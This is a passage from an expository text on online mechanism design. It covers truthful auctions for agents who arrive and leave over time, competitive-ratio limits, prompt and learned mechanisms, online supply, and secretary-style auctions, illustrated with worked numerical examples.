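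Some truthful rules don't correspond to any set of hourly prices. In the example with prices of 20 and 30, a buyer who values the item at 28 and is present for only one period loses, whichever period she comes in, so the prices for both periods would have to be above 28. A buyer who values the item at 25 and stays for both periods would then lose too, but she wins under the rule.

To allow for such rules, the designer can set a separate price for each possible window instead of each hour. These prices can't depend on the agent's reported value, and a tighter window can't have a lower price. Hajiaghayi and colleagues show that when agents can only shrink their windows, every truthful rule in their model has prices of this kind.

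The mechanism may not need reports if people must choose as soon as they arrive. *Pricing Online Decisions* (Cohen, Eden and colleagues, 2015) studies posted prices for problems such as parking. Without charges, drivers take the nearest free space, even when this forces a later driver to park much farther away. The city can instead post a separate charge for each space, based on which spaces are already taken. Each driver weighs the charge against the distance and doesn't have to tell anyone where she is going. Her best choice doesn't depend on what later drivers do, so choosing the space she prefers at the posted prices is a dominant strategy.

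But Cohen and colleagues assume that drivers can't lie about when they arrive and that they decide immediately. If a driver could circle the block until a charge fell, she would have to guess whether waiting was worthwhile. Charging her the lowest price during the time she says she can wait removes this problem, but requires her to report how long that is.

### Rules that involve chance

If a mechanism breaks ties or chooses between schedules at random, the simplest way to keep it truthful is to make honesty a dominant strategy for every possible result of the draw. For example, Jane can flip a coin to choose between equal bids, provided the result doesn't depend on when the bidders arrive or leave.

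Parkes also gives a weaker condition, under which honesty only has to be best on average over the mechanism's own random draws. It must still be best whatever the other agents report. Let x(a, d, z) be an agent's probability of winning when it reports the window (a, d) and the value z. The rule must satisfy two requirements:

- For every window, reporting a higher value never lowers the probability of winning.
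- For every value w and every window (a′, d′) inside (a, d), ∫₀ʷ x(a, d, z) dz ≥ ∫₀ʷ x(a′, d′, z) dz.

The integral is the expected gain of an honest agent with value w, because under Myerson's payment formula the agent pays w times its probability of winning, minus the integral. The second requirement therefore means that an honest agent with a longer stay must expect to gain at least as much as one with the same value and a shorter stay.

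Because of the first requirement, an agent that lies about its window still does best to report its value honestly. It then expects the gain of an honest agent with the shorter window, which the second requirement makes no greater than its own honest gain. If the rule is deterministic, the integral is the agent's value minus its critical value, or zero if the agent loses. The second requirement then restates the lemma that a tighter window never has a lower critical value.

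When winning depends on chance, a buyer who stays longer can be less likely to win. In an example from Parkes, a buyer who stays for one period has no chance of winning if she values the item at 8 or less, and her chance rises steadily to 100% at a value of 10. For a buyer who stays for two periods, the chance rises steadily from zero at a value of 0 to 50% at 10, and then to 100% at 15.

| Buyer with a value of 10 | Chance of winning | Expected payment | Expected gain |
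|---|---|---|---|
| Stays for one period | 100% | 9 | 1 |
| Stays for two periods | 50% | 2.50 | 2.50 |

The two-period buyer could guarantee that she wins by saying she had to leave early. But she would pay 9 and gain only 1, so she prefers a 50% chance at a much lower price. This assumes she cares only about her average gain. A buyer who disliked risk might lie to be certain of getting the item.

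The 2005 paper by Hajiaghayi and colleagues stated a stricter condition, that in a truthful rule an agent with a higher value and a window at least as long can never have a lower chance of winning. The example contradicts this, since a two-period buyer with a value of 11 wins only 60% of the time, while a one-period buyer with a value of 10 always wins.

The original proof assumed that each of these buyers could pretend to be the other, but in the model a one-period buyer can't claim to stay for two. Parkes credits Rakesh Vohra with pointing out the mistake and Mohammad Mahdian, one of the paper's authors, with the corrected analysis. The stricter condition is still sufficient for truthfulness, but not necessary. The correction doesn't affect the theorem for deterministic rules.

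### Markets where sellers also come and go

When buyers and sellers both have private information, the mechanism must keep them honest without paying out more than it collects. In *Models for Truthful Online Double Auctions*, Bredin and Parkes (2012) design such mechanisms for traders who each want to buy or sell one unit of the same good. In every period, the mechanism sets a price for each trader that doesn't depend on that trader's own value, arrival or departure.

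A buyer who trades pays the highest of several recent prices. The mechanism assumes a fixed limit on how many periods a buyer stays, and it counts prices starting that many periods before her reported departure. Suppose the limit is five periods, and a buyer who values the item at 6 arrives in period 10. Her prices for periods 8, 9 and 10 are 7, 5 and 4. If she reports leaving in period 13, all three prices count, and she doesn't trade because she would have to pay 7. If she can stay until period 14, the price from period 8 no longer counts, and she can buy for 5.

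Reporting a shorter stay can therefore raise a buyer's price but never lower it. Waiting doesn't help either, because the highest price so far never falls. To stop traders from overstating their stays, the mechanism holds a buyer's item until she leaves and a seller's money until the seller leaves.

The mechanism matches a buyer with a seller only if the buyer's current price is at least as high as the seller's, which prevents a deficit. This rule could give traders another reason to lie. If a buyer's price is 4 and the seller is due to receive 6, the buyer would like to push the seller's price down to 3 so that they can trade. Bredin and Parkes therefore don't let a trader's reported value affect anyone else's price while both might still trade. They also have to assume that traders don't collude or bid under several names.

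Bredin, Parkes and Duong (2011) show in *Chain* how to build a truthful market that runs over time from a truthful double auction for a single period. In their simulations, a single well-chosen price worked reasonably well when traders' values were stable. When values changed quickly or traders were scarce, the most efficient prices were those based on Preston McAfee's double auction, a truthful mechanism for traders who are all present at once.

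### Agents who want more than one thing

The theorem assumes that each agent wants one thing and that the mechanism's rules can use this information without relying on the agent's report. If agents could lie about this too, the rule would need a further safeguard. For example, the owners of computer jobs might misreport how long their jobs take. Hajiaghayi and colleagues deal with this by drawing a length at random from a list such as one, two, four and eight hours. The mechanism rejects every job with a longer reported length and reserves the full drawn length for every job it accepts. The owner of a three-hour job gains nothing by claiming two hours, because the claim doesn't change how much time is reserved. If the mechanism drew two hours, the false claim would get the job accepted, but the job would not finish.

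Drivers of electric cars may want any number of units of electricity, and each unit may be worth a different amount to them. *Price-based Online Mechanisms for Settings with Uncertain Future Procurement Costs* (Hayakawa, Gerding and colleagues, 2018) extends the pricing condition to this case. The mechanism sets a price for each quantity. That price can't depend on the values the driver reports, and it can't fall if she reports a later arrival, an earlier departure or a slower charging rate. The mechanism then gives her the quantity that is worth most to her after subtracting the price. Hayakawa and colleagues prove that a mechanism is truthful if and only if it meets these conditions, assuming drivers can't overstate their flexibility.

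*CONSENT* (2026), a framework for charging cars at buildings, similarly points out that an earlier reported departure leaves fewer possible charging schedules, so it can't reduce the lowest total cost. If drivers benefit from lower costs, this discourages them from understating their stays, but the argument doesn't cover overstatement. *Scheduling the Charge of Temporally Flexible Electric Vehicles* (2025) also looks for payments that make honesty a dominant strategy for drivers, who report their preferences when they plug in.

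When drivers can receive several units of electricity, the mechanism may start charging a car before it knows how many units the driver should get. Robu, Gerding and colleagues (2013) address this in *An Online Mechanism for Multi-Unit Demand*. Their mechanism gives each unit to the driver who values it most at the time, then cancels some of these allocations so that drivers report honestly. One version cancels units immediately, and the other waits until the driver leaves, which may mean taking electricity back out of the battery. Using data from a British trial of plug-in hybrids, they found that the mechanism could support 50% more vehicles than a simple randomised policy at the same fuel cost.

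Hayakawa and colleagues avoid cancellations by using provisional prices that can fall during a driver's stay but never rise. At each point, the car receives no more than the driver would want at the current price. A later price cut can only increase the amount the driver wants, so the mechanism never has to take electricity back.

One such mechanism charges drivers according to the cost they impose on others, which it estimates by simulating the market without them. In simulations based on the travel patterns of 340 people in Nagoya, it could earn about 32% more revenue than serving drivers in order of arrival, and could raise total value by about 14%, when electricity costs could differ from the forecast by up to 50%. But it can lose money, and it performed poorly when supply was very tight. Serving drivers in order of arrival worked well then, and also when cost forecasts were reliable.

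## How much value is lost by insisting on dominant strategies?

Jane's repaired auction makes immediate and honest reporting a dominant strategy, but it doesn't always maximize the total value to buyers. Suppose Kate can stay for two hours and values a cone at 100, while Leo has to leave after the first hour and values one at 99. The auction gives the first cone to Kate, the higher bidder. If nobody else comes, the second cone melts. Jane could have served Leo first and Kate second, for a total value of 199 instead of 100.

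Jane would sometimes make such mistakes even if every buyer were honest, because she can't foresee who will come. To measure the value lost by insisting on dominant strategies, we have to separate it from the loss due to not knowing the future.

### The competitive ratio

Computer scientists measure these losses by comparing a mechanism with an imaginary planner who knows from the start who will come, when, and with what value. A mechanism is c-competitive if, for every possible sequence of arrivals,

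planner's total value ≤ c × mechanism's total value.

The smallest c for which this holds is the mechanism's competitive ratio. A ratio of 2 means the mechanism always secures at least half of the best possible value. If the mechanism makes random choices, the ratio is based on its average value. *Online Packet Scheduling with Deadlines and Learning* (2026) describes this ratio as the standard measure for goods that expire each period.

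Parkes considers the ratio most useful when the designer has no good forecast, for example when selling a new kind of product. The ratio describes performance with the worst possible set of buyers, so a mechanism with a ratio of 2 may lose very little value with typical buyers.

### The repaired auction secures half

Jane's rule is greedy, because it always sells the current cone to the highest bidder who hasn't had one. To prove that its ratio is at most 2, go through the buyers the planner serves and charge each one's value to somebody who wins in Jane's auction:

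- If Jane also serves the buyer, in any hour, charge the buyer's value to herself.
- If Jane never serves the buyer, look at the hour in which the planner does. The buyer was there and had no cone, so Jane must have sold that hour's cone to somebody who bid at least as much. Charge the value to that winner.

Each of Jane's winners receives at most one charge of each kind, and neither charge exceeds that winner's value. The planner's total is therefore at most twice Jane's. In the example above, Kate receives charges of 100 for herself and 99 for Leo, so the ratio can't be much below 2.

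Chekuri and Gamzu (2009), in *Truthful Mechanisms via Greedy Iterative Packing*, derive the same guarantee from a property they call loser-independence, which means that a losing bidder who raises her bid either wins or leaves the result unchanged. If each hour's rule is monotone and has this property, the whole sequence is monotone, because a buyer who raises her bid can't change who wins in the hours when she still loses. Monotonicity within each hour is not enough alone, since a higher losing bid might change who wins now and leave the bidder with stronger rivals later. The method also works when several items are sold each hour and each buyer wants a particular bundle, with a ratio only slightly above 2.

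### Why no truthful auction can guarantee more

Suppose Jane had a truthful auction that always secured at least 51% of the best possible value. Assume that it makes no random choices, that honest buyers never lose money, and that losers receive no payments. Parkes shows that such an auction can't exist by comparing three scenarios, given here with numbers:

| Kate reports | Leo reports | Who else comes | Who gets the first cone |
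|---|---|---|---|
| One hour, 99 | Two hours, 100 | Nobody | Kate |
| Two hours, 101 | One hour, 99 | Nobody | Leo |
| Two hours, 101 | Two hours, 100 | Mia, for the second hour only, with a value of a million | Kate or Leo |

In the top row, serving both buyers gives a total of 199, while serving only Leo gives 100, or about 50.3% of that. Jane therefore has to serve both, and Kate has to come first. In the middle row, serving only Kate gives 101 out of 200, so Leo has to come first.

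Now suppose the bottom row describes the buyers truthfully. Jane must save the second cone for Mia, so either Kate or Leo gets nothing, and that buyer has a reason to lie. If Kate gets nothing, she could have made her report from the top row. Jane doesn't know in the first hour that Mia is coming, so she would have sold Kate the first cone for no more than 99, and Kate would have gained at least 2. If Leo gets nothing, he could have made his report from the middle row and gained at least 1.

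With closer values, the same argument rules out guaranteeing any share above half, so no deterministic truthful auction can improve on the greedy auction's guarantee. The argument only requires that Kate and Leo can falsely claim they must leave early, which they can do even if Jane checks who is still at her stand.

### What Jane could achieve with honest buyers

Computer scientists have studied the same problem without incentives, as a question about network switches. Packets of data, which correspond to buyers who never lie, arrive over time, each with a deadline and a weight that represents its importance. The switch can send one packet in each time slot, and the goal is to maximize the total weight sent.

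Even then, a rule that must choose whom to serve before later buyers arrive has to lose some value. Suppose Leo values a cone at 100 and must leave after the first hour, while Kate values one at 241 and can stay for two. If Jane serves Kate first and nobody else comes, she achieves 241 out of a possible 341. If she serves Leo first, another buyer with a value of 241 might come for the second hour only, and she achieves 341 out of a possible 482. Either way, she can end up with only about 71% of the best possible value. Using longer sequences, Hajek showed in 2001 that no deterministic rule can guarantee more than about 61.8%, which is a competitive ratio of about 1.618, the golden ratio.

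Sources disagree about when an algorithm first reached this limit, the golden ratio (about 1.618). Parkes wrote in 2007 that one already had, but in 2009 Chekuri and Gamzu gave 1.828 as the best known ratio. *A φ-Competitive Algorithm for Scheduling Packets with Deadlines* (Veselý, Chrobak and colleagues, 2018) resolves the disagreement. Earlier algorithms had reached the golden ratio only in special cases, such as when packets that arrive earlier also have earlier deadlines. For the general problem, researchers had lowered the ratio from 2 to 1.939, then 1.854 and 1.828, before Veselý and colleagues reached 1.618. Veselý's survey *Packet Scheduling* dates the result to a 2019 conference.

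Their algorithm keeps a plan, the most valuable set of waiting packets that it could still send on time if nothing else arrived. When it sends a packet from the plan, another waiting packet may take its place, so it considers both the packet's weight and the replacement's weight when choosing what to send.

With deterministic rules, Jane could guarantee 61.8% of the best possible value if buyers were honest, but only 50% if honesty has to be a dominant strategy, a loss of about 12 percentage points. The golden-ratio algorithm therefore can't be monotone in value, arrival and departure together. If it were, critical-value payments would make it truthful, and its guarantee would exceed the limit for truthful auctions.

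### When buyers can overstate their stays

The guarantee of one half also requires Jane to check that buyers stay as long as they said they would. In the earlier example with ten patient buyers, she could sell only one cone if she couldn't check. *Online Ascending Auctions for Gradually Expiring Items* (Lavi and Nisan, 2015) shows that with M items that expire one after another, the most that a deterministic truthful auction can guarantee is 1/M of the best possible value.

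The proof builds on the argument from that example. If an auction guarantees some fixed share, however small, a buyer can't get a discount by being patient, and she could miss out on a cone if made to wait while newcomers with ever higher values kept arriving. Lavi and Nisan use this to show that, with the other reports fixed, a buyer who arrives in the first hour faces a single price p for the first cone, however long she can stay. She gets that cone if her value is above p and never gets one if it is below p. If a buyer with a value below p did get a cone, she would pay less than p for it, and a buyer with a higher value would copy her report to get the same discount.

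Now suppose M patient buyers arrive in the first hour, all with values very close to 1. Each of them either gets the first cone or gets nothing, so the auction achieves a total value of about 1, although about M was possible. Lavi and Nisan avoid ties by choosing values so that none equals the buyer's price.

A simple auction reaches this limit by offering each buyer the current cone for the highest bid anyone else has made so far. The buyer with the highest value of the day always wins, and her value alone is at least 1/M of the best possible total.

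The loss occurs on an ordinary day, when the buyers' values are all alike. The auction makes bad decisions in this case because its rules must also work when values keep multiplying, however unrealistic that may seem.

### A set of reasonable strategies

Lavi and Nisan respond by giving up dominant strategies. They adapt an ascending auction in which buyers can bid on future items as well as the current one. Each item has a price and a temporary winner. A buyer who isn't winning anything can take over an item by raising its price slightly. When nobody wants to bid again, the auctioneer sells only the current item. The other prices and temporary winners carry over to the next period, when new buyers may join.

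If everyone is present from the start, each buyer does best to bid on the cheapest item she can use, as long as the others do the same. The auction then finds the best allocation. When buyers arrive over time, the choice is harder, because a buyer who expects strong competition later may prefer to pay more for an earlier item.

Lavi and Nisan call a buyer semi-myopic if she keeps bidding on some item she can use whenever one is available below her value. They don't try to predict which item she will choose. She may insist on the current item, wait for a cheap later one, or do something in between. If all buyers behave this way, the auction achieves at least one third of the best possible value, apart from a small loss due to the size of the bid increments, even if the buyers' beliefs about the future differ or are wrong.

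In the worst case, the auction achieves no more than this. Suppose Kate values a cone at 1 and can stay for two hours. She bids on the second cone, and the first goes to someone who values it at 0. Leo and Mia, who also value a cone at 1, arrive in the second hour. Leo has to leave after that hour, while Mia can stay for a third. If Mia insists on the second cone and gets it, Kate and Leo leave with nothing and nobody is left to buy the third. The total value is 1 instead of 3.

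To explain why buyers would behave this way, Lavi and Nisan define a Set-Nash equilibrium. The designer recommends a set of strategies Rᵢ to each agent i. The sets form an equilibrium if, for every combination of recommended strategies s₋ᵢ that the others might use and every strategy sᵢ available to agent i, there is some rᵢ in Rᵢ with

uᵢ(rᵢ, s₋ᵢ) ≥ uᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ),

where uᵢ is the agent's utility. An agent can therefore always find a best response within its recommended set, as long as the others stay within theirs. In the auction, the recommended strategies are all semi-myopic. Each buyer picks a tentative deadline no later than her real one and bids on the cheapest item before it. If she still has no item when it passes, she uses her real deadline.

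This is much weaker than having a dominant strategy. Kate knows that one of her recommended strategies is best, but not which one, because that depends on what the others do and who comes later, so she still has a reason to forecast. The definition is also easy to satisfy, because the set of all possible strategies always qualifies. Its usefulness therefore depends on how well the auction performs across the whole recommended set.

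A further difficulty arises when a buyer is uncertain about what the others will do. Lavi and Nisan give an example, using a closely related mechanism, in which a buyer believes that the others' choices among their recommended strategies may be correlated. Her best response on average can then lie outside her own recommended set. They leave open whether another mechanism could secure a constant share under such uncertainty.

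The designer gets a guarantee of one third, whereas dominant strategies can guarantee only 1/M, which is 10% with ten items. But the one-third guarantee depends on buyers accepting a recommendation that they can't be sure is best for them.

### Telling winners the price at once

Even when Jane can check departures, her greedy auction has a practical drawback: buyers may eat their cones before they know the price. Suppose Kate values a cone at 10 and can stay for five hours, while Leo values one at 6 and has to leave after the first. Kate wins the first cone. If nobody else comes, she pays nothing, because she could have bid zero and still got a later cone. But if four buyers who each bid 100 arrive in the second hour and can also stay until the fifth, they take all the remaining cones. Kate could then have won only by outbidding Leo, so she pays 6.

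Cole, Dobzinski and Fleischer give this example in *Prompt Mechanisms for Online Auctions* and call such mechanisms tardy. A tourist who buys a show ticket this way doesn't know how much money she has left for the rest of her trip. The seller has to collect a debt from someone who already has the goods, and the buyer has to trust the seller to calculate it correctly. In a prompt mechanism, a winner learns her price as soon as she wins.

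Cole and colleagues designed a prompt auction that also guarantees half of the best possible value. Jane would keep a candidate for every future cone, starting with an imaginary buyer who bids zero. Each new buyer competes for the cone in her window whose candidate has the lowest bid, and replaces that candidate if she bids more. When a cone's hour comes, its candidate gets it. Which cone a buyer competes for doesn't depend on her own bid, and everyone who can affect the result has arrived by the time of the sale, so Jane can calculate the winner's critical value immediately.

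To achieve this, Cole and colleagues assume everyone knows a buyer's arrival and departure times once she arrives, so she can lie only about her value. Without this assumption, the auction isn't truthful. Suppose Leo bids 10 and can stay only for the first hour, so Jane makes him the candidate for the first cone. Kate arrives in the same hour with a value of 50 and can stay for two. She competes for the second cone, because its candidate bids zero. If Mia comes in the second hour and bids 60, Kate gets nothing. If Kate had claimed she must leave after the first hour, she would have outbid Leo and gained 40.

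No deterministic prompt auction can guarantee more than half of the possible value, even when arrival and departure times are public. Suppose Kate and Leo both value a cone at 1 and can stay for two hours. Any auction that guarantees more than half must serve both, say Kate first. Leo then can't get the first cone by changing his bid. If another bid got him the first cone, that cone would have to cost the same as the second, or he would sometimes lie to get the cheaper one. But at the same price he would always prefer the first cone, in case somebody with a very high value came for the second. So even if Leo's value rises to 1,000, Jane still serves Kate first. If Mia, who also values a cone at 1,000, then comes for the second hour only, the total is 1,001 out of a possible 2,000.

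In *Efficiency of Sequential English Auctions with Dynamic Arrivals*, Compte, Lavi and Segev prove that the limit still applies if buyers never leave. They also give a simple prompt auction for such buyers that works when arrival times are private. In each round the price rises until the number of remaining bidders equals the number of unsold items. One of these bidders gets the current item at that price, and the others continue to the next round. Arriving on time and staying in until the price reaches one's value is ex post incentive compatible, though not a dominant strategy. The auction guarantees half of the best possible value, or about 63% on average if it picks the winner at random from the remaining bidders. The higher figure matches the best known guarantee for randomised algorithms with honest agents.

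Randomness also helps when buyers can lie about how long they will stay. If arrival times are public but departure times are private, a prompt and truthful mechanism by Cole and colleagues guarantees a share proportional to 1/log m, where m is the number of items, instead of 1/m. They also proved that no truthful randomised mechanism can guarantee more than half in this setting, and left open whether any could guarantee a constant share.

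### When the seller doesn't know the supply

A seller may know all the buyers but not how much there will be to sell. Suppose ten people on a quay each want one fish, and boats bring in the fish one at a time. If the buyers are honest, the seller can achieve the highest total value, however many fish arrive, by giving each fish to the person who values it most among those still without one.

*Auctions with Online Supply* (Babaioff, Blumrosen and Roth, 2009) shows that almost all of this value can be lost if honesty must be a dominant strategy and buyers must pay when they receive the fish. With n buyers, no deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee more than 1/n of the best possible value.

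As in other truthful mechanisms, a buyer's price can't depend on her bid. If she gains from winning, her bid also can't affect which fish she gets. If one bid got her the third fish and another got her the first at the same price, she would choose the bid that got her the first, in case no more boats came. A buyer who values a fish enormously must get the first one, since it may be the only one. A buyer can therefore profit only from winning the first fish, and the seller can't sell the later ones to people who value them at more than the price. If ten fish arrive and all ten buyers value them equally, the mechanism may achieve only a tenth of the possible value.

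The loss disappears if the seller can wait until the end of the day to charge. If three fish arrive, each of the three winners can pay the fourth-highest bid. The seller can't calculate that price when the first fish arrives, because it depends on how many more will arrive.

Randomising helps, but no randomised truthful mechanism can guarantee a constant share. The best possible guarantee falls at least as fast as 1/log log n as the number of buyers, n, grows. Babaioff and colleagues give a mechanism that guarantees a constant share on average if the seller knows the probability of each possible supply, and if the chance that each fish is the last never falls as more arrive. Buyers don't need to know these probabilities, because honesty is dominant for every possible supply.

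When the items differ, a mechanism can lose almost all the value even if it delays payments. *Truthful Multi-Parameter Auctions with Online Supply* (Devanur, Sivan and Syrgkanis, 2015) studies two bidders who each want one of two items. The first item is certain to arrive, but the second may not. The mechanism must allocate each item on arrival, but can calculate payments at the end. The paper proves that no deterministic truthful mechanism in which honest bidders never lose money can guarantee any positive share of the best possible value.

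Part of the difficulty is that a greedy rule can reward false reports. Such a rule gives each item to the bidder who gains more from adding it to what they already have. Suppose Alice values the first item at 51 and the second at 100, Bob values them at 50 and 60, and a bidder who holds both benefits only from the more valuable one. If both are honest, Alice wins the first item. The second would then add 49 to her value and 60 to Bob's, so Bob gets it. If Alice reports 49 for the first item, Bob wins it, and the second would add only 10 to his value. Alice then gets the second item for at most 10 and gains at least 90, compared with at most 51 from an honest report.

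The problem becomes manageable if any one of its three difficulties is removed. If the seller knew the supply, pivot payments would achieve the best possible value. If the bidders were honest, the greedy rule would guarantee at least half of that value. If all the items were identical, the seller could achieve the best possible value by charging at the end.

### Learning the allocation rule

The limits above apply to mechanisms that must handle any sequence of arrivals. A designer with data or a simulator can instead look for a truthful rule that does well on typical arrivals. Dehghan and colleagues do this by using reinforcement learning to train a neural network that accepts or rejects tasks.

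The system learns by trial and error in a simulator, where its reward is the total value of the tasks it accepts. For each new task, a neural network estimates how much more total value would come from accepting it than from rejecting it, and the mechanism accepts if the difference is not negative. Restricting the signs of the network's weights on everything the owner reports keeps the rule monotonic, however training changes it. This means that reporting a higher value can never turn acceptance into rejection, and reporting a longer duration or a need for more resources can never turn rejection into acceptance.

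Each accepted task pays its critical value. This value has no simple formula, so the mechanism searches for it between a value that the network rejects and one that it accepts. The search tracks possible rounding errors and stops when the gap is at most a millionth of a unit. The mechanism then charges slightly more than the upper end, which prevents rounding from making a more demanding task cheaper than a less demanding one. It also uses this price to decide whether to accept the task, so the guarantee applies to the rule as it runs.

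The main test used four resources. Some low-value tasks needed only the first, while some valuable tasks needed both the first and second. Accepting a low-value task could therefore block a valuable one only while the second resource was free. The third and fourth resources were related in the same way. An earlier truthful learning method used a linear rule, which can't represent both relationships at once.

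| Rule | Share of an upper bound on the best possible value |
|---|---|
| Monotone neural network | 97.8% |
| Linear rule | 93.8% |
| First come, first served | 89.0% |

Dehghan and colleagues also trained the network to imitate an existing rule. This reached 97.5% in 261 seconds, compared with about six and a half hours for reinforcement learning. The copied rule doesn't have to be truthful, because the guarantee comes from the network's structure and the payments.

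These figures are averages over simulated arrivals of a known kind, so they don't contradict the worst-case limit of one half. The researchers also trained separate networks for each kind of arrivals, and the new network was not always the best. On one test with a single resource, it achieved 91.2%, compared with 94.6% for another monotone network. On two other tests, the linear rule was already competitive.

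The structure did matter for honesty. The researchers trained a network without any restrictions and searched for profitable lies. In its most exploitable version, they found a profitable lie in 43% of the situations they checked, compared with 29% for a network that was monotone only in the reported value.

*Online Mechanism Design with Predictions* (2023) distinguishes value-strategyproofness, which prevents gains from lying about value, from time-strategyproofness, which also prevents gains from lying about arrival and departure. The guarantee from Dehghan and colleagues covers value, duration and resource needs, but not the time of the report. They leave for future work the case of owners who can delay their reports.

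In the four-resource test, an owner who could wait to report a task might well gain by doing so. The network often rejects a low-value task while the second resource is free but accepts the same task when that resource is busy, so an owner facing rejection could hold the task back until then.

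## Can a seller learn prices from the same bidders it charges?

Dehghan and colleagues trained their network in a simulator, so no real bidder could influence what it learned. A seller with neither a simulator nor past data has to learn from the people it is selling to. Suppose Jane wants to sell her old car and has no idea what it is worth. She can learn this from early bids, but if she uses them to set a price for later bidders, everyone would prefer to bid later.

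### The secretary problem

Without incentives, Jane's problem resembles the secretary problem. An employer interviews a known number of applicants one at a time, in random order, and can rank each against those she has already seen. She wants to hire the best applicant but must hire or reject each one on the spot.

Her best rule is to reject some initial share x of the applicants, however good they are, and then hire the first one who beats everyone before. Suppose there are many applicants and the best one comes at point y, where 0 is the start of the sequence and 1 is the end. If y is later than x, the employer reaches her only if the best of the earlier applicants was among those rejected at the start, which has probability x/y. Averaging over all possible positions, the chance of hiring the best applicant is

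∫ₓ¹ (x/y) dy = −x ln x.

The chance of success is highest, at 1/e or about 37%, when x is also 1/e. Parkes notes that with 10,000 applicants, the employer should reject the first 3,679.

To apply this to auctions, Parkes lets an adversary choose the bidders' values and the pairs of arrival and departure times, but assumes that values are matched to these pairs at random. Without this assumption, no auction in this setting can guarantee a fixed share of the best possible value, because a bidder with a far higher value might always come next. The assumption is reasonable for selling a used car, but less so for airline seats if the travellers who would pay most tend to book late.

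### Watching first, then posting a price

Suppose Jane expects six bidders. Following the 1/e rule, she watches the first two bids (6/e, rounded down), then sells to the next bidder who offers more than the highest of them, at that highest bid. The first four bidders come from an example by Parkes, with values here in thousands of dollars:

| Bidder | Arrives | Leaves | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kate | Day 1 | Day 7 | 6 |
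| Leo | Day 3 | Day 7 | 2 |
| Mia | Day 4 | Day 8 | 4 |
| Nina | Day 6 | Day 7 | 8 |

If everyone is honest, Jane watches Kate and Leo and sets a price of 6. Mia won't pay that, so Nina buys the car for 6 and Kate gets nothing.

Kate can do better by waiting until day 5 to bid. Jane then watches Leo and Mia instead and sets a price of 4. Kate is the next to bid, so she buys the car for 4 and gains 2. The rule isn't monotone, because Kate wins by arriving late but would lose by arriving early. It would be truthful if every bidder left as soon as she had bid, since nobody could then choose whether to be watched or served.

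### Selling to the best early bidder

In *Adaptive Limited-Supply Online Auctions*, Hajiaghayi, Kleinberg and Parkes (2004) removed the reason to wait by giving the early bidders a chance to buy. As before, Jane watches the first two bids. If the higher bidder is still there when the second bid arrives, that bidder buys the car immediately at the lower of the two bids. Otherwise, Jane sells it at the higher of the two bids to the next person who bids at least that much.

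In the example, Kate is still there when Leo bids on day 3, so she buys the car for 2. If Kate had waited until day 5, Jane would have sold the car to Mia for 2 on day 4.

More generally, let p and q be the highest and second-highest early bids. Nobody gains by lying about value or timing:

- The highest early bidder pays q if she is still there. If she waits until the watching is over, another bidder takes her place in the group that Jane watches. The highest bid in that group is then at least q, so waiting can't lower her price, and someone else may buy the car first.
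- Any other early bidder can win at once only by bidding above p, and would then pay p, which is at least her value. If she waits instead, the price is still at least p.
- A bidder who arrives later faces a price that she can't change, and waiting only gives others time to buy.
- A bidder who must leave before the watching ends gets nothing. She could claim to be staying longer, but Jane would sell her the car only after she had gone.

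The last point makes the rule monotonic-late, so Jane doesn't have to check when bidders leave. She still needs to know roughly how many will come, because that determines how long she watches.

### How much the auction guarantees

On average, the auction achieves at least about 1/e of the highest value when there are many bidders. According to *Online Mechanism Design with Predictions*, a 2019 result by Correa and colleagues implies that no auction can guarantee more. That limit applies even if bidders are honest, so making honesty a dominant strategy does not reduce the best worst-case guarantee here. In Jane's ice cream auctions, by contrast, honest bidders would have allowed a better guarantee.

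Revenue is harder to guarantee. Hajiaghayi and colleagues compare it with the second-highest value, which a second-price auction would raise if everyone were present at once. Suppose bidders arrive one at a time and Jane watches the first share x of them. She raises at least the second-highest value if the second-highest bidder arrives while she is watching and the highest arrives later. This has probability x(1 − x), which is greatest when she watches half.

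| Share of bidders watched | Chance that the highest bidder wins | Chance that she also pays the second-highest value |
|---|---|---|
| 37% | 37% | 23% |
| 50% | 35% | 25% |

Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove a guarantee of a quarter of the second-highest value. Parkes proves a lower guarantee of 1/e², or about 14%, for the version in which the seller watches 1/e of the bidders. This guarantee also holds when bidders' stays overlap.

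Hajiaghayi and colleagues also showed that no truthful auction can guarantee more than two thirds of the second-highest value, which left a wide gap. *Online Mechanism Design with Predictions* partly closes it by proving that auctions can guarantee at most a quarter if they never price the item above the highest bid so far. Auctions that sometimes set a higher price, such as twice that bid, might do better when values are far apart, but the paper conjectures that a quarter is their limit too.

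### Bidding under a second name

Kate could also exploit Jane's count of bidders by sending a second bid of one cent from another email address on day 1. This would complete the group of two that Jane watches, and Kate would buy the car for one cent instead of 2,000 dollars.

*False-name-proofness in Online Mechanisms* (Todo, Mouri and colleagues, 2012) gives a similar example in which the highest early bidder has to leave before the second bidder arrives. She gets nothing by bidding honestly, but if she adds a tiny bid under a false name, the seller stops watching while she is still there. Checking identities makes this harder, but she could still ask a friend to place the extra bid.

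Todo and colleagues extend the monotonicity test to rule out such bids. The extended test requires that a bidder who can win with several identities also win with one, if her single bid is at least the total of her winning bids and her stay covers all of theirs. Adding an identity then can't lower her critical value. They also design an auction that requires knowing the distribution of arrival times but not the number of bidders. If every bidder leaves as soon as she has bid, the auction guarantees a quarter of the highest possible total value for a large number of identical items.

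### When bidders never have to leave

The repaired auction relies on early bidders who either wait for Jane's decision or lose interest in the car when they leave. In *Incentives in Online Auctions via Linear Programming*, Buchbinder, Jain and Singh study buyers who expect an answer as soon as they bid but would be happy to buy at any later time. If Jane refused everyone in the first half of the sale, these buyers would all wait until the second half to bid.

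Buchbinder and colleagues therefore give early bidders at least as good a chance of winning as later ones. Suppose Jane expects 100 bidders and wants to guarantee as much revenue as possible. She sells only to a bidder who beats every earlier bid, and charges the highest of those earlier bids. For the first 75 bidders, she also draws lots to decide whether to sell to such a bidder. If the 30th bidder is the highest so far, that bidder has about a 25% chance of getting the car, while the 60th would have about a 66% chance. After the 75th, Jane always sells to a new highest bidder.

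Jane becomes more willing to sell over time, but a later bidder is less likely to be the highest so far, and somebody may already have bought the car. These effects balance exactly for the first 75 bidders, who each have a 1 in 150 chance of buying the car. The chance then falls to about 1 in 260 for the last bidder. The expected price also rises with time, so a buyer who doesn't know how her value ranks has no reason to wait. However, Jane keeps the car more than a third of the time.

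The auction guarantees 3/16 (about 19%) of the second-highest value. Another version sells to the highest bidder about 30% of the time. Buchbinder and colleagues prove that both figures are the best possible for the underlying hiring problem when later applicants can't have a better chance of being hired than earlier ones.

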